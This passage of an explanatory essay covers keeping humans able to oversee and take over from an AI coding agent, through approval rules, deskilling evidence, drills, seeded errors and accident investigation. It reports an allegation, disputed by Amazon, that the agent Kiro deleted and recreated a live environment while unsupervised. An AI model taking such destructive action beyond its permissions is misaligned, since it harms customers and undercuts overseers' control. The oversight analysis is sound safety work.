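Any engineer in the payment team could pause the agent, but a malicious one could at worst delay some improvements by doing so. She would need a colleague's approval to release new refund code, and the system should choose that colleague at random so that she can't wait for a friend or the quickest reviewer. The approval rule also gives honest engineers a veto, because they can withhold approval if they are ordered to release something they think is illegal. The company would lose that veto if it let an obedient AI act as the second approver.

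Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement as a whole, and it has several weak points. One is that the second approver may not read what she approves. If she only glances at log messages, four out of five malicious edits to them will still get through. The two-person rule therefore has to cover log messages that can cause money to be moved, and she needs time to read them.

Stopping a system can also be dangerous. The payment company counts customers being unable to pay as a loss, so an engineer who shuts down the whole service on the busiest shopping day has done serious harm. Shutting down a ventilator or an aircraft's engines could be far worse. Designers can let one person put the system into a state that a hazard analysis has already found safe, such as running yesterday's code with new changes paused. Any other shutdown would need two people, or a fallback if there is no time to find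 a second person.

Undoing a change is harder to classify, because it stops one version of the code and releases another. If Tuesday's change closed a security hole, an engineer who restores Monday's version reopens the hole. The team could let one person undo most changes but require two people to undo a security fix.

Some problems have to be fixed before a second person can approve the fix. A payment company can wait while an engineer finds a colleague, because it can refund the few more customers who are charged twice in the meantime. But a pilot with twenty seconds to act has no time to get approval, so the designer has to accept some risk from a malicious pilot to let an honest one save the aircraft.

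The two-person rule is weakest against the person in charge. If the chief executive wants an illegitimate change, two employees who depend on him for their jobs may both approve it, and the records will show that everyone followed the procedure. He could also abolish the rule, so changing the approval rules should require approval from two people, at least one of whom he can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor or a regulator.

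## Keeping people able to take over

An engineer with the authority to undo a harmful change also has to know how. She may lose her skill at diagnosing payment faults after two years of approving the agent's code instead of writing it herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how a designer can cause this problem by trying to remove human error.

### Bainbridge's argument

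Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries such as chemicals and power. She describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer's own errors can then cause much of the trouble, and the operators still have to do the tasks "the designer cannot think how to automate", usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Watching a process doesn't keep people good at taking it over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so someone who has only watched for a long time may be a novice again. Yet people usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. They also have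 to work out what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but an engineer woken by an alert at two in the morning can't.

In 1983, automatic systems typically handled normal operation and people handled the rest. The payment agent also handles unusual requests, so the work left to people is no longer just the hardest part. People deal with faults the agent doesn't detect and cases that depend on information it can't access, and they take over when it is unavailable. Some of this work is easy, such as restoring yesterday's code.

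Bainbridge's point about practice applies more strongly to such an agent. She noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, but an agent that resolves the odd cases takes that experience away too. Her objection to monitoring also still applies, since it is strange to ask people to judge the decisions of a system that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Engineers have one advantage over her operators, because they can test code before it runs, while operators must act as a chemical process continues.

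She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this to the whole discipline, arguing that training, procedures, design and automation are meant to control human variability, yet few of them would work without that variability.

### Endoscopists working without AI again

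The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and the date of each examination determined whether it was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

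The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. In the second period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' earlier rate without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse. But the figures would look much the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The largest falls were also at the centres with the highest starting rates, some of which could have been high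 by chance.

If the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost any skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and three months is a short time in which to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the AI, and more practice might do little to change that.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

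| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced group, the confidence interval rules out a drop in the odds of more than about 24%, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. The evidence on the inexperienced group is weaker, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and all seven had gained experience by then.

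The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed small growths. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre, also found no decline in detection during examinations without AI. These studies are a reason to check for skill loss, but not good evidence that it is common.

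### Learning with AI

The risk looks greater for people who have not yet learned the skill. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who programmed with AI and 26 who programmed without it. The AI group scored 89% on the coding tasks, and the other group scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of the other group. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the other group.

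People remember best the code they typed themselves, and they can forget a line and still be able to program. But a payment engineer needs some memory of the code to guess where a fault might be. The group without AI also spent nearly twice as long on the hardest task, so the extra time may explain some of the difference between the groups.

*Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) summarises a randomised trial that tested learning more directly, with nearly 1,000 students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one would presumably leave students who ask for answers with even less to work out.

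### Training people by letting them make errors

Most training tries to prevent errors. In *error-avoidant training*, people follow step-by-step instructions to the right answer. In *error management training*, they get basic information and difficult tasks, and have to explore. The trainer tells them to expect errors, repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!", and doesn't step in when something goes wrong. The idea is that trainees find out from their errors where their understanding is faulty, and learn to stay calm and work out what happened.

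Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. On average, error management training beat the alternatives by 0.44 standard deviations, but the advantage depended heavily on the test:

| What the studies measured | Advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Performance during training | No significant difference |
| Performance after training | 0.56 |
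| Tasks like those in training | 0.20 |
| New tasks that needed a new solution | 0.80 |

With an advantage of 0.80, the average person with error management training would outperform about 79% of the comparison group on a new kind of task. With an advantage of 0.20, they would outperform about 58%. Encouraging errors also helped by itself, since people who explored with this encouragement did slightly better than people who only explored (0.19).

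Trainers can easily miss these benefits and choose the wrong method if they look only at performance during training. In an experiment in *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, the error-avoidant group did better during training but worse on new tasks afterwards.

Twenty-one of the 24 studies taught people to use software or search databases, and most participants were students. Where a study had tasks of different difficulty, Keith and Frese counted only the hardest, which may have increased the average advantage. But a later trial found the same pattern in work closer to code review. In *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned trainee emergency doctors to three versions of a one-hour course on reading brain scans. One group answered difficult questions before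 seeing the explanations and got about half of them wrong. Another answered easy questions, and the third went straight to the explanations.

On unfamiliar scans, the groups scored 61%, 45% and 41%. On familiar ones, all three scored about 74%. The test came straight after the course, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Only 64% of the first group finished, compared with 80% of the third. If weaker doctors were more likely to drop out, the true difference is smaller. Still, dropouts alone can't easily explain a gap of 20 points on unfamiliar scans and none on familiar ones.

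The payment team therefore needs both kinds of training. Undoing a live change is a fixed procedure that engineers may have to carry out quickly, so they should rehearse it until they get it right every time. Finding out why customers are paying twice is a new problem each time, so they should practise it by trying things and making mistakes.

### A schedule for the payment team

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if managers dismissed the idea. The table adapts her suggestion to the payment team, using invented hours that fit the team's workload.

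| Practice | Cost | Sign that skill is fading |
|---|---|---|
| Each engineer spends four hours a fortnight changing payment or refund code without AI | 10 hours a week for the whole team | Similar work takes longer than it used to, or colleagues find more faults in it |
| A two-hour drill each month, on the copy of the service that holds no real money | About four hours a week, including preparation | The team takes longer to find and undo the fault, or the same person finds it every time |
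| A new junior engineer works with a senior one for six months before approving changes alone | Four hours a week of the senior engineer's time, and a salary | The junior can judge a change with the agent's summary but can't explain it without |

This takes 18 of the team's 33 spare hours a week. A serious incident could use up nearly all 33, so practice will sometimes have to wait. If the manager cancels practice three times in a row, the team is too busy to stay competent.

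Each drill should vary a fault the agent has made before. For example, if the agent once retried a failed payment and charged the customer twice, the second charge in the drill might come from the refund code or from a line in a log message. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so trainers should teach general ways of investigating instead of one response per fault. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, also recommend rehearsing for times when the AI is unavailable or its output has got worse. No one should count an engineer's errors in a drill against her, or she will stop exploring.

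The company should measure performance with and without AI separately, as van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend in a letter about the Polish study. Suppose an automated check stops 15 of the agent's 20 harmful changes each week and the engineers stop three of the other five. If the engineers later stop only one, their own catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, but the combined rate falls only from 90% to 80%, which may not alarm anyone.

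The company should also count serious faults separately. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors in the study found invasive cancers more than twice as often without AI as with it, though AI raised the overall detection rate. The study wasn't randomised, so AI may not have caused the difference, but a total made up mostly of trivial finds could have hidden it. Likewise, if the payment team's engineers caught more misspelt help pages but fewer double charges, a single total could hide the drop in double charges caught.

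One engineer's results will vary too much from month to month to be informative. In the Norwegian study, six endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, while the group averages hardly changed. The team's trend over several months is a better guide, and known mistakes planted among real changes (seeded errors) can provide more evidence.

### How juniors gain experience

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. A junior on the payment team would once have started with small edits and fixes. A company gives those tasks to AI most readily, so it has to deliberately give juniors another way to learn.

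For the first two months, the junior could write her own version of a few changes a week before opening the agent's, then explain the differences to the senior engineer. She could ask an AI for hints but not for code. Next she could review real changes without the agent's summary, while the senior engineer makes the final decision and tells her what she missed. In the last two months she could lead the drills. She may benefit especially from early error practice, because the first-year doctors in Aliaga and colleagues' trial gained the most from difficult questions.

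Good results with AI don't show that a junior is learning. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between their patients, they were no better after using it than before. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents described by Liu and colleagues, those with two months' experience and an AI assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The researchers thought AI might speed up learning, and it may have, but the comparison alone doesn't show what the newer agents could do without it. Liu and colleagues suggest giving less experienced staff occasional tasks without AI to find out.

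### Which skills to let go

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing a skill is not always harmful. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and can attend to something else, as they did with calculators. The endoscopists might look less hard for each growth but take more care to examine the whole bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve what people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

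A better AI can make a system safer even if people become much worse at taking over. Suppose people have to take over ten times a year and fail in 10% of cases, which makes one failure a year. If a better AI cuts takeovers to one a year, and lack of practice raises the failure rate to 40%, there will be 0.4 failures a year. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. That may be true per takeover, but it doesn't follow that these systems need the greatest investment in total.

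The payment team can make a similar calculation. Its reviews take 167 hours a week and stop about 12 harmful changes, or one for every 14 hours. The unaided work and the drills together also take 14 hours a week, so they are as good a use of time as reviewing if they help the team catch one more harmful change a week. If the agent makes 20 harmful changes a week, the practice has to keep the catch rate five percentage points higher than it would be otherwise. If a better agent makes only five, the difference has to be 20 points, which is much less plausible. The team would then have to justify the practice by its value on rare bad days, such as the day the card network changes its rules.

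Before dropping a skill, the company should ask what would happen if nobody had it on the day the AI failed:

- If the work can wait, the skill can go. No customer loses money if a new feature arrives a week late, so most engineers don't need to be able to write one alone.
- If stopping is cheap and safe, the system should stop by itself. The agent could pause whenever the automated check is down, and the engineers would never have to face all 20 harmful changes alone. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown in such cases, and an automatic response where a failure develops within seconds.
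- If people need the skill to judge the AI's work, it has to stay for as long as they are approving that work. An engineer who can't tell from the refund code what a customer will receive can't review it.
- If people would have to act within minutes and no safe automatic response exists, the skill has to stay however rarely they use it.

By this test, the ten hours of unaided coding are the most doubtful part of the schedule. They make sense only if writing payment code keeps engineers good at reading it, which is plausible but unproven. If the catch rate hasn't improved after six months, the team could spend those hours reviewing changes without the agent's summary. The team should be more reluctant to give up a skill that only one person still has, because nobody will be able to teach it after she leaves.

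## Testing people and AI together and monitoring them in use

Suppose a vendor offers the payment company a second AI system that puts a risk score from 0 to 100 beside each change. The vendor has tested the scores and found them usually right. The company still doesn't know how many harmful changes its engineers will stop, because an engineer who sees a score of 4 beside a harmful change may read the change less carefully than without a score. The company has to test the engineers and the scores together, then keep measuring once the scores are in daily use.

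Asking the engineers won't establish whether the scores help. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, whose theory of brittle teams came up earlier, have been testing people and AI together at Ohio State University since 2020, using a method they call Joint Activity Testing. People work through a set of cases with and without the AI. The researchers choose cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly, and report the results for each kind separately.

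Their largest study appeared in June 2025, and they describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions:

- no help from AI
- a percentage showing how likely the AI thought an emergency was
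- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations

They rated how concerned they were about each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they were more concerned about patients heading for an emergency than about the others.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured as the gap between participants' concern ratings for emergencies and for other patients, so it could fall by more than 100%. Suppose that without AI they gave emergencies an average of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points, a 100% decline would close it, and a 120% decline would leave participants slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

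The annotations made little difference when the prediction was also on the screen, even when the highlighted data didn't support it. Without the prediction, they had a similar but weaker effect. Rayo's explanation, in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), is that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar that overwhelmed everything else. The annotations might therefore have had more effect if the prediction had been less prominent. The study is good evidence against assuming that an explanation will protect people from a wrong answer, but it tested only one kind of explanation.

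The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy without it. The nurses and the algorithm could have covered each other's weaknesses, but misleading predictions led participants to misjudge those easy cases. Like most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, they didn't reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. A company that tests only cases that people find hard would miss this problem, so it should include some that people find easy and the AI gets wrong.

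Nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, who took part through a course activity. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how working nurses would do. Participants couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague, and they rated their concern rather than deciding what to do. With only ten cases, the results at each extreme must depend on a few patients. Since the researchers chose the cases, the study can't show how often an AI would mislead nurses on a real ward.

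The average depends heavily on how often the AI worsens performance. If an AI improved performance by 60% in nine cases out of ten and worsened it by 110% in the tenth, the average gain would still be 43%. A hospital might reasonably accept that, but only if it knew about the tenth case and had some other way to protect the patient.

### A joint test for the payment team

The company could test the risk scores on old changes whose effects it already knows. It would choose harmful changes with high, middling and low scores, and sound changes with the same range. Each engineer would see half of them with the score and half without, and colleagues would see the opposite halves. Nobody would review the same change twice. The results for the harmful changes might look like this:

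| Score on a harmful change | Share of harmful changes | Caught without the score | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (right) | 80% | 60% | 84% |
| Middling | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Low (wrong) | 10% | 70% | 20% |

When each kind of change is weighted by how common it is, the catch rate rises from 60% to 74%. The company would let through about five harmful changes a week instead of eight. But it would miss four-fifths of the harmful changes with low scores, most of which its engineers used to catch. If those changes are mostly in the refund code, customers could lose more money even though fewer faults reach them.

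A simple average of the three rows would mislead in the other direction. It falls from 60% to 51% because the test deliberately includes far more bad scores than the engineers would normally see. The company therefore needs the separate rows and a realistic estimate of how common each row's situation is.

It should also check whether the engineers add anything to the scores. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) argues that a shared workflow is worth keeping only if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In this example, automatically blocking every change with a high score would stop 80% of the harmful ones, more than the engineers stop when they see the scores. But if 5% of sound changes also get high scores, it would block 49 sound changes a week. The engineers may contribute mainly by letting those changes through.

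These comparisons are expensive because a senior engineer may have to redo a task without AI. The same paper proposes a way to choose which tasks are worth repeating. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) suggests saving money by using cheaper substitutes for team tests while designers try out ideas, and reserving tests with real participants mainly for systems close to release. It would also keep tests of the AI alone. This is sensible as long as nobody treats the substitutes as proof. A simulated nurse would have been useful in the Ohio State study only if its designers had already known how real nurses respond to a red bar.

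Morey and his co-authors admit that their method is slow, costly and demanding to run. They also warn against simply patching each failure a test finds. If the scores are wrong about log messages, the vendor can correct that, but the scores will later turn out to be wrong about something else. The test should therefore also show whether engineers can notice a bad score and recover from it. The team's first design principle is that a machine should show people where it doesn't match the world, even when it can't detect the mismatch itself. Following that literally would be hard, but a score could at least come with a list of what it left out, such as the weekly refund run.

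### Planting known errors

After release, the company no longer knows which changes are harmful, so it can't calculate a catch rate from its ordinary records. One solution is to seed known errors, as airport security has done for years.

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so many countries require airports to project recorded X-ray images of weapons onto the images of passengers' bags. This makes weapons seem more common, gives screeners feedback and lets managers measure how many of the projected weapons screeners find. At many European airports, a screener who falls below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

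Threat image projection depends on realistic images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to judge 600 images from one European airport. The screeners found 34% unrealistic, either because the weapon was oddly placed or because no attacker would hide it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags.

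Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the projected weapons. Some of that success could come from learning to recognise fake images, which wouldn't help screeners find a real gun. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners elsewhere. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much fake images inflate the detection rate, but it is a reason not to assume that screeners detect real weapons as often as projected ones.

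Seeding might also help people find more real faults. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage task in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a rate of 2%, the same as the payment agent's, also lowers detection. People look at fewer objects and more readily answer that nothing is there.

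Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Adding 50 seeded displays to 250 ordinary ones, with feedback after each seeded one, helped students find more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In another experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the seeded targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but not Os.

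An eye-tracking experiment suggested why. Seeding raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked earlier at shapes that resembled the usual seed, but they didn't look at more of the display. If the payment company plants only double charges, its engineers will probably get better at spotting them but may still miss a refund sent to the wrong customer.

Seeding had less encouraging results in a simulated search for tumours, where Chen and Howe compared it with having two people check each image. With the more realistic images, seeding increased both correct detections and false alarms, so people became more willing to say "tumour" but no better at recognising one. The groups were small, and Chen and Howe cite studies of cervical and baggage screening in which bursts of frequent targets did improve people's ability to distinguish targets from everything else.

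Making engineers readier to object might still benefit the payment team. Suppose seeding raises the catch rate from 60% to 70% and the false override rate from 1% to 2%. Each week the engineers would stop two more harmful changes and block about ten more sound ones. This would be worthwhile if a missed fault does more than five times as much harm as a wrongly blocked change.

### Measuring the payment team's catch rate

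The company plants 20 harmful changes a week for ten weeks. They look like the other changes in the queue, but the system sends them only to the safe copy of the service, whatever the engineer decides. Reviewing them takes a little over three of the team's spare hours each week. The engineers know that some changes are planted but not which ones.

Of the 200 seeded changes, the engineers catch 120:

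catch rate = 120 / 200 = 60%

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

95% interval = 60% ± 1.96 × 3.5, or about 53% to 67%

The earlier reliability estimate implied a catch rate of 71%, which lies outside this interval, so the engineers are probably catching fewer harmful changes than it predicted. Even 60% may be too high, because the seeded changes double the share of harmful changes in the queue to about 4% and the engineers know that someone is checking.

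The result also depends on which faults the company plants. The engineers caught 110 of the 150 seeds in substantial changes but only ten of the 50 in small edits. If the company had left out the small edits, it would have measured 73% and concluded that the earlier estimate was about right. The interval accounts for chance but not for a poor choice of seeds. The company also cannot easily plant the faults that matter most, because it will copy the ones that somebody eventually noticed.

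Seeded errors measure only the catch rate. To find the false override rate, the company needs another engineer to examine a sample of the blocked changes and judge whether they would have done harm.

Two hundred seeds are enough to judge the team but not to rank its members. Each of the five engineers sees only 40, so even if all were equally good, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 percentage points by chance. A manager who rewarded the engineer with 70% and retrained the one with 52% could well be responding only to chance.

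### Why override rates and review times make poor targets

Managers often prefer figures that their software already records, such as the override rate. The payment engineers block 22 changes a week, 12 harmful and ten sound, which is an override rate of 2.2%. If a manager worried about rubber-stamping sets a target of 5%, the engineers can meet it by blocking 28 more sound changes. If the manager is worried about delay and sets a target of 1%, the engineers can block only ten changes, so they must let through at least two of the 12 harmful ones they now block.

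A minimum review time is just as easy to satisfy, because an engineer can leave a change open while she answers her email. Honest compliance may also do damage. If everyone must spend exactly ten minutes on every change, including the small edits that now take three, the refund code loses almost a third of its review time. Chen and Howe report that forcing people to search longer did not reduce misses in a difficult search task.

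These figures are still useful when nobody's bonus depends on them. If the time spent on refund code drops from 15 minutes to 5 in a week, someone should ask why. The seeded catch rate should also be kept separate from pay, because engineers who lose pay for missing seeded errors have a reason to tell each other what those errors look like.

### AI that watches the workers

A company could also have an AI watch for signs that an engineer is about to make a mistake. Gursel and colleagues reviewed 58 studies published between 2013 and 2024 and sorted such systems into four types. Descriptive models look for patterns in past errors, predictive models estimate the risk of future errors, prescriptive models recommend what to do, and generative models produce new data or text, such as a summary of an incident. More than half of the studies analyse errors or accidents afterwards, and only about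 a quarter try to catch an error or help people as they work.

Some of the predictive systems monitor people's bodies. One uses a ship lookout's gaze pattern to estimate how quickly they will react, another uses bodily signals to judge whether nuclear workers are fit for duty, and a third predicts fatigue at sea. If such a system works, it could alert a tired lookout to rest before a collision. But the review mainly describes what researchers have built. It reports that data on human error are scarce and that models built for one setting often don't work in another, even within the same industry. Gursel and colleagues add that people may rely too heavily on the warnings, which could cause new errors.

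Several nuclear systems in the review warn operators when they depart from the emergency procedure. These warnings would catch a skipped step, but they would also go off when an operator had recognised that the procedure didn't fit the situation, because the software compares her actions with work as imagined. A warning that she can dismiss by giving a reason might do little harm. But if the system counts each departure as an error and reports it to her manager, she may follow the wrong procedure to the end.

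Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves workers' performance, and found that it increases their stress whatever form it takes (*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*). The researchers include Tara Behrend, who described the surgical trainees' fear of being recorded. In an earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, they reported that workers have better attitudes when monitoring is open and less invasive.

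*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reports much the same result from 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the employer's resources. These averages are small, and even the largest accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress. The link with counterproductive behaviour may also arise because companies with more misbehaviour monitor more. The analysis also suggests that performance targets and feedback make the effects on workers worse, which is a concern for seeded errors because they usually come with feedback. A private message explaining a missed fault is probably easier to bear than a monthly league table, though neither meta-analysis tested that comparison.

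Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The payment company could not use a camera to work out which engineers were angry or unhappy. The ban doesn't cover systems that detect tiredness, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance is legal but counts as high-risk. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using it, but EU lawmakers have postponed that duty, among others, to December 2027. Data protection law already limits what employers may collect, with or without AI.

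### Two dashboards

The payment manager could have either of these on the wall:

| | Errors by engineer | State of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | Harmful changes each engineer approved, seeds she missed, her average review time | Spare hours, changes waiting, share of live faults undone before a customer lost money |
| Can detect | Someone who approves everything in seconds, or never catches one type of fault | Rising workload, slow recoveries |
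| Will miss | Overload that affects everyone, faults nobody has found | Engineers with plenty of time who trust the AI too much |
| Likely abuse by managers | Punishing people for bad luck | Treating spare hours as waste and filling them |
| Likely abuse by engineers | Avoiding refund code, hiding mistakes | Skimming changes to shorten the queue |

Suppose the agent's output rises from 1,000 changes a week to 1,150. At ten minutes each, the team's spare time falls from 33 hours to about eight. The team dashboard would show this within the week. The individual dashboard might show nothing for months, until someone traced customer complaints to particular approvals, and then it would show five engineers getting worse at once.

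A count of recoveries can mislead, because a team that lets more faults through has more to recover from. Suppose eight harmful changes go live one week and the engineers undo six in time, then 16 go live the next week and they undo ten in time. Recoveries have risen from six to ten, but the number of faults that cost customers money has also risen, from two to six. The dashboard should therefore show how many faults went live and how many did harm, beside the share that the team undid in time. Prizes for recoveries might even tempt someone to release a fault they already knew how to fix.

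The team dashboard is the better one to put on the wall, with the seeded catch rate for each type of change added to fill its main gap. Each engineer can see her own seeded results privately. The access records that help detect a malicious insider belong in a separate store, where nobody uses them to score ordinary work.

A few individual results are too extreme to keep private. If one engineer catches only ten of her 40 seeded faults while the team averages 60%, luck is not a plausible explanation and her manager needs to know. The manager should find out which changes she reviews and when, because an engineer who always reviews the Friday queue may score worse than colleagues who see the same faults on a Tuesday morning.

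## Investigating accidents, near misses and ordinary work

The payment engineers let about eight harmful changes through each week. Suppose one such change charges some customers twice, and an investigator traces it to the engineer who approved it. He writes "human error" in his report, and her manager sends her on a training course. The report is accurate, but the screen still hides the middle of long files, where the code for the second charge was, so one of her colleagues will probably approve the next change like it.

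"Human error" identifies the last person who could have stopped the loss. To prevent another one, the company needs to know why she didn't.

### What a systems investigation asks

Leveson's nurse, who didn't give a patient a required drug before surgery, could easily have been the end of such an inquiry. A traditional analysis would treat her omission as the root cause. Investigators applied Leveson's systems methods only after the third such event. Their findings fit four steps:

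| Step | The nurse's case |
|---|---|
| Establish what each person knew | The nurse didn't know that this new operation required the drug. The doctor was confused about who should give it. Everyone thought somebody else was doing so |
| Work out why their actions made sense | Leaving the drug out had done no harm in similar cases, and the doctor and nurse had never needed to discuss it when handing over a patient |
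| Find the missing controls | No procedure required anyone to check that the patient had received the drug, and the electronic record offered no easy way to find out |
| Decide what to change | The handover, the assignment of responsibility, the information in the record, and the way the hospital introduces new operations |

Retraining this nurse would have left the next one in the same position. Leveson adds that declining to blame anyone doesn't prevent a repeat either. "The system failed" is no more useful a finding than "human error" if nobody has to change anything. The last step also involves choices. The hospital had good reasons for not using the record to specify who gives the drug, so adding a question at the handover might be better than redesigning the record.

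The order of the steps also affects what an investigator notices. An investigator who starts from the customers' complaints already knows that the payment change was harmful, so the engineer will look careless for spending only four minutes on it. If he starts from what her screen showed, he is more likely to notice the hidden lines.

### Amazon's outages

Press reports have linked several of Amazon's service failures to AI coding tools. Most of the reporting began with the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed staff and internal documents. *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* (Jacobs) covers the failure of a tool that shows customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) and *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cover repeated failures of the retail website in March 2026, one of which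 lasted six hours. Amazon disputed the first reports in a February statement and the later ones in a March statement.

| | Reported | Confirmed by Amazon | Denied by Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | Engineers let Kiro, an AI agent, make changes unsupervised. It deleted and recreated a live environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours | One service in one region failed briefly. An engineer had broader access than expected | AI caused the failure |
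| AWS, earlier in 2025 | Another AI tool, Q Developer, played a part in an outage | | A second event affected AWS |
| Retail website, March 2026 | An internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them | In one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki | AI-written code caused any of the failures |
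| Response | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff | Colleagues must review access to live AWS systems. Amazon has updated its internal guidance | Engineers who use AI tools face new approval requirements |

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records it as an allegation. Rogelberg, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon required the senior approvals, but Amazon denies this.

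Amazon attributed the December failure to "user error", specifically access controls that someone had set up wrongly. That could mean a mistake by whoever granted the access, by whoever used it, or both. In March, Amazon also blamed user error but added that its systems had let the error do more damage than they should have, which is halfway to a systems finding. An investigator would go on to ask:

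- What did the engineer in December think that level of access allowed? Did Kiro show its plan before acting?
- Did colleagues also let Kiro work without review?
- Why could one engineer's access put a live environment at risk, and what slowed the recovery?
- How could the engineer in March have known that the wiki was out of date, and whose job was it to correct it?
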